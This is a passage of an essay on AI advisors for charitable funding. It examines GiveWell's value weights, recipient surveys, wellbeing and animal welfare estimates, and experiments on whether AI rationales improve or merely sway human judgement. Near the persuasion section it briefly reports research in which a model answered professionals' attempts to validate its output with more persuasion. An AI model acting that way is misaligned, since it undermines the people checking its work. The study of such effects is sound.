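The fourth view moves justification from the single decision to the system that produces it, so someone must still defend the weight of 119, the bar of 8 and the choice of who hears appeals. Lazar accepts that institutions can sometimes meet their duty to the public this way, depending on how much is at stake for each person and how practical it is to explain individual decisions.

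A board that defends its rules before it sees the applications cannot shape the argument to suit a favourite, and critics can examine one set of rules closely instead of a thousand fluent letters. But a mistake in the rules will affect every decision made under them, and a second reviewer who applies the same rules will not catch it.

Good results would not be enough either. Lazar imagines someone who follows an astrologer's advice in everything and happens to do well. That person is less in control of their life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Trustees who follow a well-tested advisor without knowing which values it applies are in a similar position, even if its forecasts are good.

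Patient A, who does not get the liver, also needs to hear more than that the hospital's system passed its audit. The patient should be able to learn which rule put B first, why the hospital adopted it, and what the hospital recorded about A's age and prognosis. A's family could then check the record for mistakes while there is still time to appeal.

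## Whether the value weights can be defended

An advisor that calculates which allocation is best needs a number for how much saving a child's life counts relative to raising incomes. Supporters of the first view think some numbers are better supported than others, so an advisor can choose one and defend it. Supporters of the third view doubt that any number has enough support to settle the matter for other people. Looking at where the weights used in practice come from helps in judging between these views.

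GiveWell has documented its weights better than any other funder. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028. But in GiveWell's podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, calls the comparison between lives and incomes a philosophical question and doubts that GiveWell has any particular advantage in answering it.

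### From staff votes to a survey of recipients

Until 2019, GiveWell asked its own staff for weights and used the median. Some staff thought about how long a person would otherwise have lived, others about a family's grief or how much adults earn for their households. By early 2019, the staff valued averting a child's death at 48 income doublings and an adult's at 85. GiveWell saw two weaknesses in this method. Its staff knew little about the lives of the people it was trying to help, and the weights could jump when someone joined or left.

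GiveWell paid IDinsight to survey people living in extreme poverty. In 2019, surveyors interviewed about 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya who consumed about $300 a year on average. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the survey's two main methods.

In the first, surveyors asked respondents to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and how much they would pay for a vaccine or medicine that cut this to 15. The average answer for a young child was $204. It takes 200 such purchases to prevent one death, so the answers imply a value of about $40,800 per life. IDinsight divided this by $286, the yearly consumption of a typical recipient of cash transfers, and got a weight of about 143 income doublings.

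In the second, respondents chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme would save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. Surveyors raised the number of cash transfers to see when people would switch. This method gave a weight of 318.

| Source | Child under five | Older person |
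|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| Weights GiveWell adopted in November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| Weights GiveWell adopted in 2020, for deaths from malaria | 117 | 83 |

GiveWell chose the figure of 100 itself. Neither method produced that number, although the survey and other arguments for valuing health more led GiveWell to raise its weights. It explained that many people would find it reasonable to treat all deaths equally, and that it used round numbers to show how imprecise the weights were. The change had little effect on its recommendations that year.

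### The donors' share

GiveWell still needed weights for different ages, so in 2020 it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors. It asked them only whose deaths they would rather prevent, not how they would trade lives against income. GiveWell's current age pattern gives 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 10% to the weights of one staff member, which were near the staff median, and 30% to a standard measure of the years of life lost to each death (GiveWell, 2020).

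That measure was partly a stand-in for the survey of recipients, whose results by age GiveWell found too erratic to use directly. For instance, respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- and nine-year-olds, probably because so few people had answered each question.

GiveWell gave the donors' answers the most weight mainly because it found them the most plausible. But if a funder trusts a source because its answers look sensible, the source adds little independent support for what the funder already believed. The donors were also mostly men, and so few women answered that GiveWell could not tell whether women would value newborns differently.

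The weights reflect the values of both recipients and donors, but GiveWell decided whom to ask, how much each group would count and which answers to set aside. Recipients' answers helped to double the weight of a child's death relative to income, and they overturned the staff's view that adults' lives should count for more. Donors mostly determined the finer differences between ages. IDinsight suggests that consulting recipients may make GiveWell one of the world's most democratic private foundations. That may well be true, even though recipients did not vote on the final weights, since few foundations ask them such questions.

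The weight for disability has even weaker support, because neither survey asked about it. GiveWell calculated it by dividing the value of averting a death by the years of life remaining, then averaging the results over everyone aged ten or older. When the age pattern changed in 2020, the value of a healthy year fell from 3.3 to 2.3 income doublings.

That is enough to reverse the foundation's choice between malaria medicine and clubfoot treatment. With GiveWell's 2019 weights, $10,000 would buy 200 units of value through malaria medicine and about 313 through clubfoot treatment. With the current weights, it buys the 254 and 218 units calculated earlier. An advisor's recommendation could switch from clubfoot treatment to malaria medicine even though nobody had learned anything new about clubfoot or asked anyone how bad it is.

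GiveWell openly says that after long work on its value weights, "we remain unsatisfied". It describes its current approach as a series of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments without a clear rationale. Some of its staff would choose very different weights.

In September 2025 GiveWell responded to this disagreement by adding the second ratio mentioned earlier, of about 50 income doublings per life, for programmes that mainly raise incomes. It planned to spend up to $10 million on such programmes in the first year, and it calls its weights "a necessary tool, not an absolute truth" (GiveWell, 2025). The choice of ratio can greatly change how programmes compare. GiveWell estimates that doubling the value of income would lift an income programme from 6 to 12 times its benchmark and a life-saving programme from 10 to 12, so the two would tie. The life-saving programme would gain mostly because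 healthier children earn more as adults.

Using two ratios at once breaks the rule that every decision should use the same ratio. GiveWell's defence is that it does so openly, for a small part of its budget, on behalf of people who weigh income more heavily. This is reasonable, but it is closer to the third view's idea of dividing money among sets of values than to the first view's single calculation.

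### How much the survey answers can support

GiveWell decided in 2020 that it could not rely on the survey as a "coherent and accurate picture" of what people prefer. One reason was that only 34% of respondents could say at first whether a risk of 1 in 100 was larger than one of 2 in 1,000, though more than 90% got it right after up to two explanations.

A more serious problem was that respondents did not offer proportionally more for larger reductions in risk. In an early test, 94 people would pay only about twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective, so the implied value of a life was about a fifteenth as high when surveyors asked about the larger reduction. If the same pattern held in the main survey, the weight of 143 would drop to about 10. IDinsight had asked about a reduction of 5 in 1,000 to make its results comparable with other studies, and that choice strongly influenced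 the weight.

People in rich countries make similar mistakes with small risks, so the fault lies mainly with the method, not these respondents. Purchases don't clearly show how much people value health either. Families in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine, which could mean that they value health less than the survey suggests or that they don't know how well the medicine works.

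In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight about $300,000 to review newer research and try better questions. The plan was to test the best methods on about 100 people in each of two countries. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, staff saw only a 15% chance that a full follow-up survey, if GiveWell funded one, would move the ratio for young children by more than half.

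IDinsight began with interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March 2025, then ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India, in May and June. It was trying to reduce hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would choose and what they would choose if the choice were real. Surveyors tried several ways of doing so:

- They asked respondents to explain the question back to them and to say how certain they were of their answers.
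- They warned respondents that people often answer imaginary questions differently from how they act, and gave them time to think.
- They tried reward schemes designed to encourage honest answers. One, the Bayesian Truth Serum, favours answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Another asks people what others would choose and rewards good guesses.

None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. IDinsight also found that a quarter of Kenyan respondents refused the trade outright, almost the same share as six years before.

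### People who will not trade a life for money

Across the 2019 survey, 38% of respondents chose to save more children even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. How a funder counts these people can change the weight more than anything else in the survey. The estimated value of a life was about $201,000 (702 income doublings) in Ghana, where 52% made this choice, and about $14,500 (51 doublings) in Kenya, where 24% did. Both estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors several times larger than the estimates.

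People may have meant what they said. Some respondents told surveyors that life is sacred and that nobody can compare it to cash. In 2025 many again said they refused out of moral duty, and they kept refusing even with extra time and clearer explanations. The share who refused in Kenya was also similar six years apart, which fits a settled conviction better than confusion.

The other reading is that the question failed. Nobody in these villages has had to choose between a child's life and transfers to thousands of families, and saying "cash" to a stranger might seem callous. The strongest evidence for this reading comes from new questions IDinsight asked in 2025. Many people also refused to trade treatment for childhood anaemia against cash, and nearly everyone refused when the choice was about access to contraception for a young woman who was not yet pregnant. If refusal came from a belief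 in the sanctity of life, it should have been rarer for contraception. People may simply dislike taking something important from one person to give money to others. IDinsight got more usable answers about contraception when it guided people through imagining the situation and asked what they would pay.

The question also left out the effect of cash transfers on infant deaths. According to GiveWell, newer studies show that fewer infants die in households that receive a $1,000 transfer. Ten million dollars would pay for 10,000 such transfers, which might well save more than one child. Respondents who chose the single life may have thought they were putting lives first when they were choosing the option that saves fewer. A surveyor could test this by telling people about the deaths that cash prevents and asking again.

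Each reading is probably true of some people, and neither justifies the easy ways of handling refusals. GiveWell wrote in 2020 that such answers might be a true preference but were "not helpful for resource allocation". An answer can be unhelpful for that purpose and still be what someone believes, but treating a refusal as a very large number misrepresents it too.

A better approach is to report the refusals separately. About half of the people who switched to cash did so at or below $30,000 per life, or about 105 income doublings. They and the 8% who always chose cash make up roughly 35% of respondents. The other 65% wanted a higher value or would not trade at all. GiveWell's weight of 100 is therefore close to the median among those who would trade, and lower than most of the sample would have chosen.

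Even a perfect survey would not settle how far a funder should defer to it. Respondents know better than the funder's staff what an extra dollar does for a family living on less than a dollar a day, but that doesn't make them authorities on whether a five-year-old's death is worse than a forty-year-old's. The survey also can't include the children whose lives are at stake, because they are too young to answer.

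### Measuring wellbeing instead of preferences

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to measure. People are poor at predicting how a change in their lives will make them feel, and they tend to overrate whatever a question draws their attention to. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes instead to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives now and see what changes their answers. Its unit is the WELLBY, one extra point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year.

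To value income, the institute used four results from trials of cash transfers in Kenya. Recipients' life satisfaction rose, and the gain then faded by about 32% a year. A transfer produced about 5.4 WELLBYs for the household, although 2.2 of those depend on an assumption about family members the trials did not survey. The institute scaled this total up to a full doubling of consumption and divided it among the household's members, which gave about 1.4 WELLBYs per income doubling.

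To value a child's life, the institute multiplied the years the child would lose by how far the child's life satisfaction would be above the neutral point, the level at which living is neither better nor worse than not existing. For a child who would die at 4 but could otherwise expect to live to 66 with a life satisfaction of 4 out of 10, a neutral point of 2 gives a loss of (4 − 2) × 62 = 124 WELLBYs. A neutral point of 0 gives a loss of 248. With a neutral point of 5, the middle of the scale, the result is negative, and saving the child would count as a harm.

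Nobody knows where the neutral point is. A small British survey put it at about 2, and IDinsight's equally small sample put it at 0.56. Researchers have used both 0 and 5. The institute used a range from 0.05 to 2.5.

It then needed a theory of why death is bad. If death is bad because of all the wellbeing a person misses, averting a young child's death is worth 154 income doublings. Another theory holds that the loss is smaller because a two-year-old has little psychological connection to the adult they would have become, which lowers the weight to 33. In the earlier choice between one child's life and 90 income doublings, an advisor would recommend malaria medicine on the first theory and cash on the second.

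The institute presented these figures as a demonstration, not as weights for a funder to adopt. They improve on surveys of preferences in one respect, because researchers can observe how long cash makes people more satisfied. But the figures still depend on disputed value judgments about where to set the neutral point and which theory of death to use.

Changing the unit may also matter less than expected. In 2023 GiveWell estimated that $1,000 produced 17 WELLBYs through StrongMinds, a psychotherapy charity, and 70 through mosquito nets. A funder with a higher neutral point would get a smaller figure for the nets, because each life saved would count for less.

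### Weights for animals

The disagreements get much wider when a funder compares people with animals. Rethink Priorities has estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species as fractions of the human range. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst experiences an animal can have at a given time. Rethink Priorities assumes that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

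Nobody can measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so researchers looked for more than 100 traits that might indicate it, such as how an animal learns, makes decisions and responds emotionally. They combined the evidence in several models, then adjusted for the chance that the species has no experiences at all and for how fast its experience might run. For chickens, the middle estimate was 0.332, with a range from 0.002 to 0.869. Rethink Priorities warns that this estimate does not make three chickens equal to one person, because it compares the strength of experiences, not the value of lives.

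Suppose a caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be, and moving her out of the cage reduces that to a quarter. Under the middle estimate, with equal room for good and bad experiences, improving a year of life for 12 hens does as much good as giving one person a year of healthy life. It takes 2,000 hens at the low end of the range and fewer than five at the high end. Few campaigns for better cages would look equally good at both ends.

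Critics object that the traits may have little to do with how intensely an animal feels. The method also records most traits as either present or absent, even though parental care, for example, differs greatly between chickens and humans. Some results look odd, such as bees ranking above salmon, which Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. It kept that result because it had no principled way to change it, and it admits that it cannot independently check whether any of the estimates are accurate.

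Rethink Priorities defends its assumptions about value by replying that dropping the focus on pleasure and pain would lower the estimates by about two-thirds at most. That reply does not address the choice of traits. The middle estimate for shrimp is 0.031, about 30,000 times the figure that a user of its quiz suggested based on neuron counts. Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders, though it thinks they are the best available. An advisor should pass on that description along with the numbers.

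### What an advisor may claim for a weight

An advisor can defend a weight as a particular group's choice, made for stated reasons from within a known range, but not as the correct one. For example, it might write: "I weighted a child's death at 100 income doublings, the figure GiveWell chose in 2019. Its staff had said 48, and two survey methods gave 143 and 318. Estimates based on life satisfaction range from 33 to 154. Over a third of the people surveyed rejected the comparison."

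The advisor should be careful about counting agreement between funders as extra support. Coefficient Giving weights deaths at different ages similarly to GiveWell because it decided to follow GiveWell, as it explained when it made the change under its former name, Open Philanthropy. A language model that had read both funders' websites could easily assume that they had reached the same conclusion independently.

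The range of estimates then shows whether the dispute affects the recommendation. In the $10,000 example, malaria medicine and cash do equal good if saving a life is worth 7.5 income doublings, and every estimate in the advisor's statement is well above that. The advisor can therefore calculate and recommend, as supporters of the first view say. When saving one life costs as much as 90 doublings, some estimates are above the break-even value and others are below it, so the advisor should say what the choice depends on, as supporters of the third view want. It should do the same for clubfoot, because the weight for disability came from a formula.

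Better evidence could narrow some of these ranges. Surveyors could ask about disability directly, and about several sizes of risk. Researchers could study the risks that people in poor countries accept for higher pay, evidence that GiveWell had not built into its weights as of July 2025. Longer studies of cash transfers would show how long recipients' gains in satisfaction last. IDinsight recommends letting people discuss such choices in groups, which might show whether those who refuse to trade still refuse after hearing their neighbours' arguments.

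A funder can't use a survey to determine whether it should respect that refusal when it spends money on other people's behalf. But it can at least decide how to count refusals before it sees the next results, while it doesn't yet know which method will produce the weight it prefers.

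## Whether written justifications improve judgement or only win agreement

Most trustees will encounter an advisor's value weights in a written argument, however carefully the advisor supports them. Supporters of the second view want that argument because people who lose out deserve reasons. Supporters of the fourth view worry that it wins trust the advisor has not earned. Part of their dispute is about how a justification affects its readers, which researchers can test.

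### Measuring reliance without a right answer

Most experiments test for overreliance, meaning that people follow AI advice they should have rejected. Researchers give people a mix of correct and incorrect advice and explain only some of it. If the explanations improve judgement, people follow more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect. If people follow more of both, the explanations only win agreement.

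A foundation choosing between malaria medicine and clubfoot treatment can't use this test, because neither recommendation is incorrect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or whether it seems coherent and understandable, from its utility, or whether it helps people achieve their goals. Asking trustees whether they found a memo clear and convincing wouldn't replace the test, because they would be rating the memo's plausibility rather than its utility.

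One substitute for a verifiable best answer is to plant a flaw in the justification. Suppose a memo recommends clubfoot treatment because $10,000 will correct 80 cases, but the attached budget shows that it will correct only eight. That is a mistake whatever the trustees value. If they follow this memo as often as a sound one, they are not checking it. The flaw can also be an inconsistency in the values, such as treating a child's death as equivalent to 100 doublings of income in the paragraph on malaria and 50 in the paragraph on cash.

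Another substitute is to ask trustees for their values before they see any advice. Take a group who say that averting one child's death is worth more than correcting four cases of clubfoot. On the figures used earlier, those values favour malaria medicine. Researchers could then recommend malaria medicine to half of the group and clubfoot treatment to the other half, with or without a justification. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

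| | Follow advice to fund malaria medicine | Follow advice to fund clubfoot treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 80% | 40% |
| With a justification that helps | 90% | 20% |
| With a justification that only persuades | 95% | 70% |

A justification that improves trustees' judgement helps them see which option fits their values, so they also reject more of the advice that doesn't fit. One that only persuades makes them more likely to accept advice whether or not it fits.

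This test has a weakness, because people sometimes change their values for good reasons. A trustee who had never thought about a lifetime with clubfoot might read about it and decide that four cases are worse than one death. Researchers could show such trustees the best argument on the other side and ask again a week later. If the trustees still hold their new view, it looks more like a considered judgement.

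Researchers can also compare people's decisions with those of an independent panel. This is the easiest option when an organisation already has expert reviewers, but it measures agreement with the panel, including its values.

### The MIT Solve experiment

The experiment closest to real grantmaking used applications to MIT Solve, whose audit of its screening tool was discussed earlier. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe how 228 people screened 48 proposals drawn at random from 531 submissions to a 2024 health equity competition. The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, mostly undergraduates at a business school.

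Screeners passed or failed each proposal on five criteria. Three were largely factual: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. The other two, which MIT Solve's staff considered subjective, were whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time.

OpenAI's GPT-4 judged every proposal against each criterion and wrote a rationale of around 200 words each time. Every screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, GPT-4's verdicts alone, and GPT-4's verdicts with rationales. Screeners could always read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

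Across 3,002 decisions, screeners who saw GPT-4's verdicts were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The effect of the rationales depended on what GPT-4 had recommended and why. The table shows the share of proposals that screeners passed.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI recommendation | Verdict alone | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
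| Reject on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Adding a rationale to GPT-4's rejections made screeners about 12 percentage points more likely to follow them when the criterion was subjective, but made no significant difference when it was factual. So the rationale had more influence when screeners had fewer facts to check it against. Without any recommendation, screeners had passed more than three-quarters of the proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria.

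Experts followed GPT-4's recommendations to reject proposals about as much as non-experts did. But when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal and gave a rationale, the pass rate rose by about 16 points among non-experts and only 3 among experts.

Expertise seems to protect people from bad advice more when they can check the advice against a fact. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A clinician can see something in the image that contradicts the advice, but a reviewer who thinks a proposal deserves a second look has no evidence that definite to counter a fluent argument against giving it one.

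Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks in three of the four sessions to gauge how closely screeners examined each application. Screeners who clicked more generally rejected more proposals. When GPT-4 had rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, this link was significantly weaker among screeners who saw rationales, and the researchers conclude that people who engaged more deeply were more willing to override the AI. When GPT-4 had rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion, the link was stronger among screeners who saw only the verdict than among those who saw no recommendation. The researchers suggest that screeners who saw only the verdict went to the application to find out what was wrong, while those who also saw a rationale felt they didn't need to.

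The clicks are weak evidence for either conclusion. Some screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted the AI. In the study's estimates, screeners given rationales who clicked more were slightly more likely to accept a factual rejection. For subjective rejections, the link between clicking and accepting was similar with and without a rationale.

### Whether the rationales led to better choices

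Following the AI more often brought screeners closer to MIT Solve's usual standard, so it was not necessarily a mistake. The organisation normally screens out about half of its applications, but screeners without an AI recommendation passed 68%. They told interviewers that they tended to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, whereas GPT-4 had instructions to pass only applications that clearly met the criteria.

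To measure quality, the team asked MIT Solve's judges to rate the same 48 proposals. The next table shows how much higher the judges rated the proposals that screeners passed than the ones screeners rejected. A larger gap means the screeners agreed more with the judges.

| Judges' rating of | No AI recommendation | Verdict alone | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
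| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Likely impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened the gap, and adding rationales to the verdicts had no clear further effect. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) drew the same conclusion and warned that rationales might lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential more often.

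The team's latest account is more critical of rationales. TECHNIS, an innovation research group, published the abstract to announce a November 2026 talk by Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers. According to the abstract, verdicts alone improved decisions, measured against independent experts, but verdicts with rationales did not, because they substantially increased wrongful rejections. A rejection was wrongful if the expert panel thought the proposal should have advanced (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*).

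The three analyses cover the same decisions but disagree about whether verdicts with rationales beat no recommendation. They agree that rationales made people more compliant without improving on the verdict alone. There seems to be no independent replication yet. The model also dates from 2024, and newer models write better arguments, which could be more accurate or harder to resist. Trustees with a month to consider a grant may resist a rationale more easily than screeners working against an on-screen countdown.

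MIT Solve still uses AI for the first round of screening. In *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, it reports that a tool halved screening time in 2025, when MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications, and that novice reviewers benefited most from AI help. But MIT Solve is not yet ready to send the AI's rationales to applicants.

### Nurses, fact-checkers and puzzle solvers

Later studies suggest that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on the task. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when it forecasts too many staff on an early shift. This is a small allocation problem that involves value weights, because the system minimises a total penalty for wrong staffing levels and broken scheduling rules.

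Each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", which named the penalty that the change would reduce most. The nurses and shift planners who tried the system generally liked the explanations. But the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the suggestions or how confident they felt in their decisions. This shows why a satisfaction survey is a poor guide to what people will do, though it doesn't prove that the explanations had no effect. A few words naming a penalty may also be less persuasive than a 200-word argument.

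In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied fact-checking with 208 online workers. Each worker saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, a figure for the system's certainty, and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. Some workers also got a written explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of the system's uncertainty. The workers then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

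Participants found the evidence most useful, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they saw an explanation. They opened the documents less often when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the evidence. The study can't show whether trust caused this difference. If it did, a written justification would most influence the trustees least inclined to check it.

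*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on reasoning puzzles with right answers. In one, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. They got 37% right on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was almost unchanged at about 49%, but their confidence went up.

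In a larger experiment with similar puzzles, the AI was wrong on four of every ten. Students who saw an explanation written by a language model found the right answer in only 16% of those cases, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI assigned to each answer. There were only 20 students in each group, and the differences in this rate between the four kinds of AI support were not statistically significant (p = .055).

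The team first published its results as "The Persuasion Paradox". According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), that version claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase users' confidence and reliance. In August 2026 the researchers changed the title and concluded that no single kind of support always works. Their experiment on verbal logic supports the change.

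### When a justification is cheap to check

In that third experiment, 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, but this time explanations written by a language model helped them a great deal.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
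| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students given the model's explanations followed more of the correct advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, which is what a helpful justification should achieve. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, but they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

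Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit problems that are already in words. A reader can compare a claim about an argument with the argument on the page, but has to translate a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture. This interpretation is uncertain because the two experiments also used different AI models.

Earlier research fits their suggestion. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking the AI's explanation of a text was as hard as doing the reading task, and people accepted the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos, who studied the problem at Stanford, argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

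By this standard, a three-page memo on why a child's life matters more than a healthy foot is a poor justification, however well written, because checking it takes as much thought as making the decision. A trustee can check this sentence in seconds: "$10,000 averts two deaths or corrects eight cases, so malaria medicine is better if you value one death averted above four cases corrected." None of these experiments tested such a sentence on trustees, but it is easy to check, which seems to be what helped the students who answered the LSAT questions.

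Justifications can also show people that they disagree with an advisor's values. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked people to act as lenders, with AI predictions of who would fail to repay. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being women or not being White, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. They could not have raised this objection from the prediction alone. This strongly supports the second view, because the explanation changed decisions by giving people a moral reason to reject the advice.

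### Moral advice and persuasion

Chan's lenders could see which facts had counted against a borrower. Readers of a language model's argument for a grant may find nothing so specific to object to, and the argument can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

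In a final study, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children. This does not show that donors gave more wisely, because an AI system might have been just as good at raising money for a much less effective charity.

These systems were trying to persuade, which an advisor should not do, but the reason they succeeded matters for advisors too. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that AI's advantage came from producing more information, faster. Coached human experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and length. A trustee who reads ten accurate points for malaria medicine and none for clubfoot treatment may be in much the same position as those donors.

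Questioning the advisor may not help much. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model responded with more persuasion.

In a 2023 study of moral advice, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants shifted their own judgements towards the answer they had read, and underestimated how much it had influenced them. The study resembles the test of giving people opposite recommendations, and the advice mostly won agreement rather than improving judgement.

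In a later study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers found that people followed advice without an argument as readily as advice with one. This was also true when they attributed the advice to a moral advisor instead of a chatbot. They suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice because it gives them an easy way out.

That result differs from the MIT Solve result, where rationales did make people more compliant on subjective questions. One possible reason is that the screeners had already formed an impression of each application and needed an argument to give it up, while people facing a dilemma may just have wanted an answer. If the dilemma result also holds for grants, dropping explanations, as some supporters of the fourth view propose, would preserve most of the advisor's influence and give trustees less to object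 to.

### Designs that have helped

Some designs help people use an advisor's reasons without simply deferring to them. The most direct one puts the evidence beside the recommendation. In Warren and colleagues' study, people could open the documents on the same screen, and relied on them throughout. The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment in which the AI linked to its sources, and participants clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. An advisor that claims a charity can treat eight children should therefore show the relevant line of the budget, not just cite the report that contains it.

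Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked it less. After the MIT Solve experiment, several screeners asked to form their own opinion first. Lane and colleagues thought this could protect independent judgement but would take more time and effort for each proposal.

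Committing to an answer early can also make people stubborn. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, when students disagreed with an AI about a visual puzzle, those least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. Such resistance helps only when the AI is wrong. It may be enough for a foundation's trustees to write down their value weights in advance and leave their choice of programme open.

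Researchers have also varied the content of explanations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) supports explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make. The MIT Media Lab cites research in which systems that asked questions supported people's reasoning better than systems that gave answers. Evaluative AI, which shows evidence for and against each option, has had mixed results.

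Probabilities are useful only if they are reliable. In the visual puzzles, the AI usually spread its probabilities over several answers, so students could see that it might be wrong. On the law school questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

Advisors should also state figures instead of describing them. Dizikes (2026) reports in *Confirmed* that people are more likely to describe a statistic without giving the number when they want to convince others that it is high or low.

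Explanations can't help people who avoid reading them. In Chan's study, lenders whose bonuses depended on repayment still asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations, which might have shown them discrimination they would have felt bad about ignoring. This avoidance faded when the explanations covered only financial matters. A grants officer with a weekly target for clearing applications might also avoid opening a page that shows how little weight the advisor gives to disability. The foundation can state that weight in the same sentence as the recommendation, so the officer can't avoid seeing it.

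## Whether an advisor's choices should match the public's

Nobody can verify whether funding malaria medicine or clubfoot treatment is the better choice, but researchers can ask the public to choose and compare their answers with an advisor's. Several studies have compared language models with people this way and show how their choices differ, but they don't show whether an advisor should choose as most people do.

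### Choosing between kidney patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models from 2024 and 2025 14 questions that earlier researchers had put to people. Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis, or how many family members depended on them. Nine questions varied only one of these factors, and five varied two or more. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

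Like most people, the models preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. But when patients differed only in how many dependants they had, GPT-4o favoured the one with more, as people did, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

People disagreed with each other far more than any model varied between runs. Across the 14 questions, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. These figures seem to measure how consistent each group was, not how often models agreed with the public. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest model figure, 6.2%. If the study had counted answers against the human majority, reversing the public's choice on even one question would have put Haiku above 7%.

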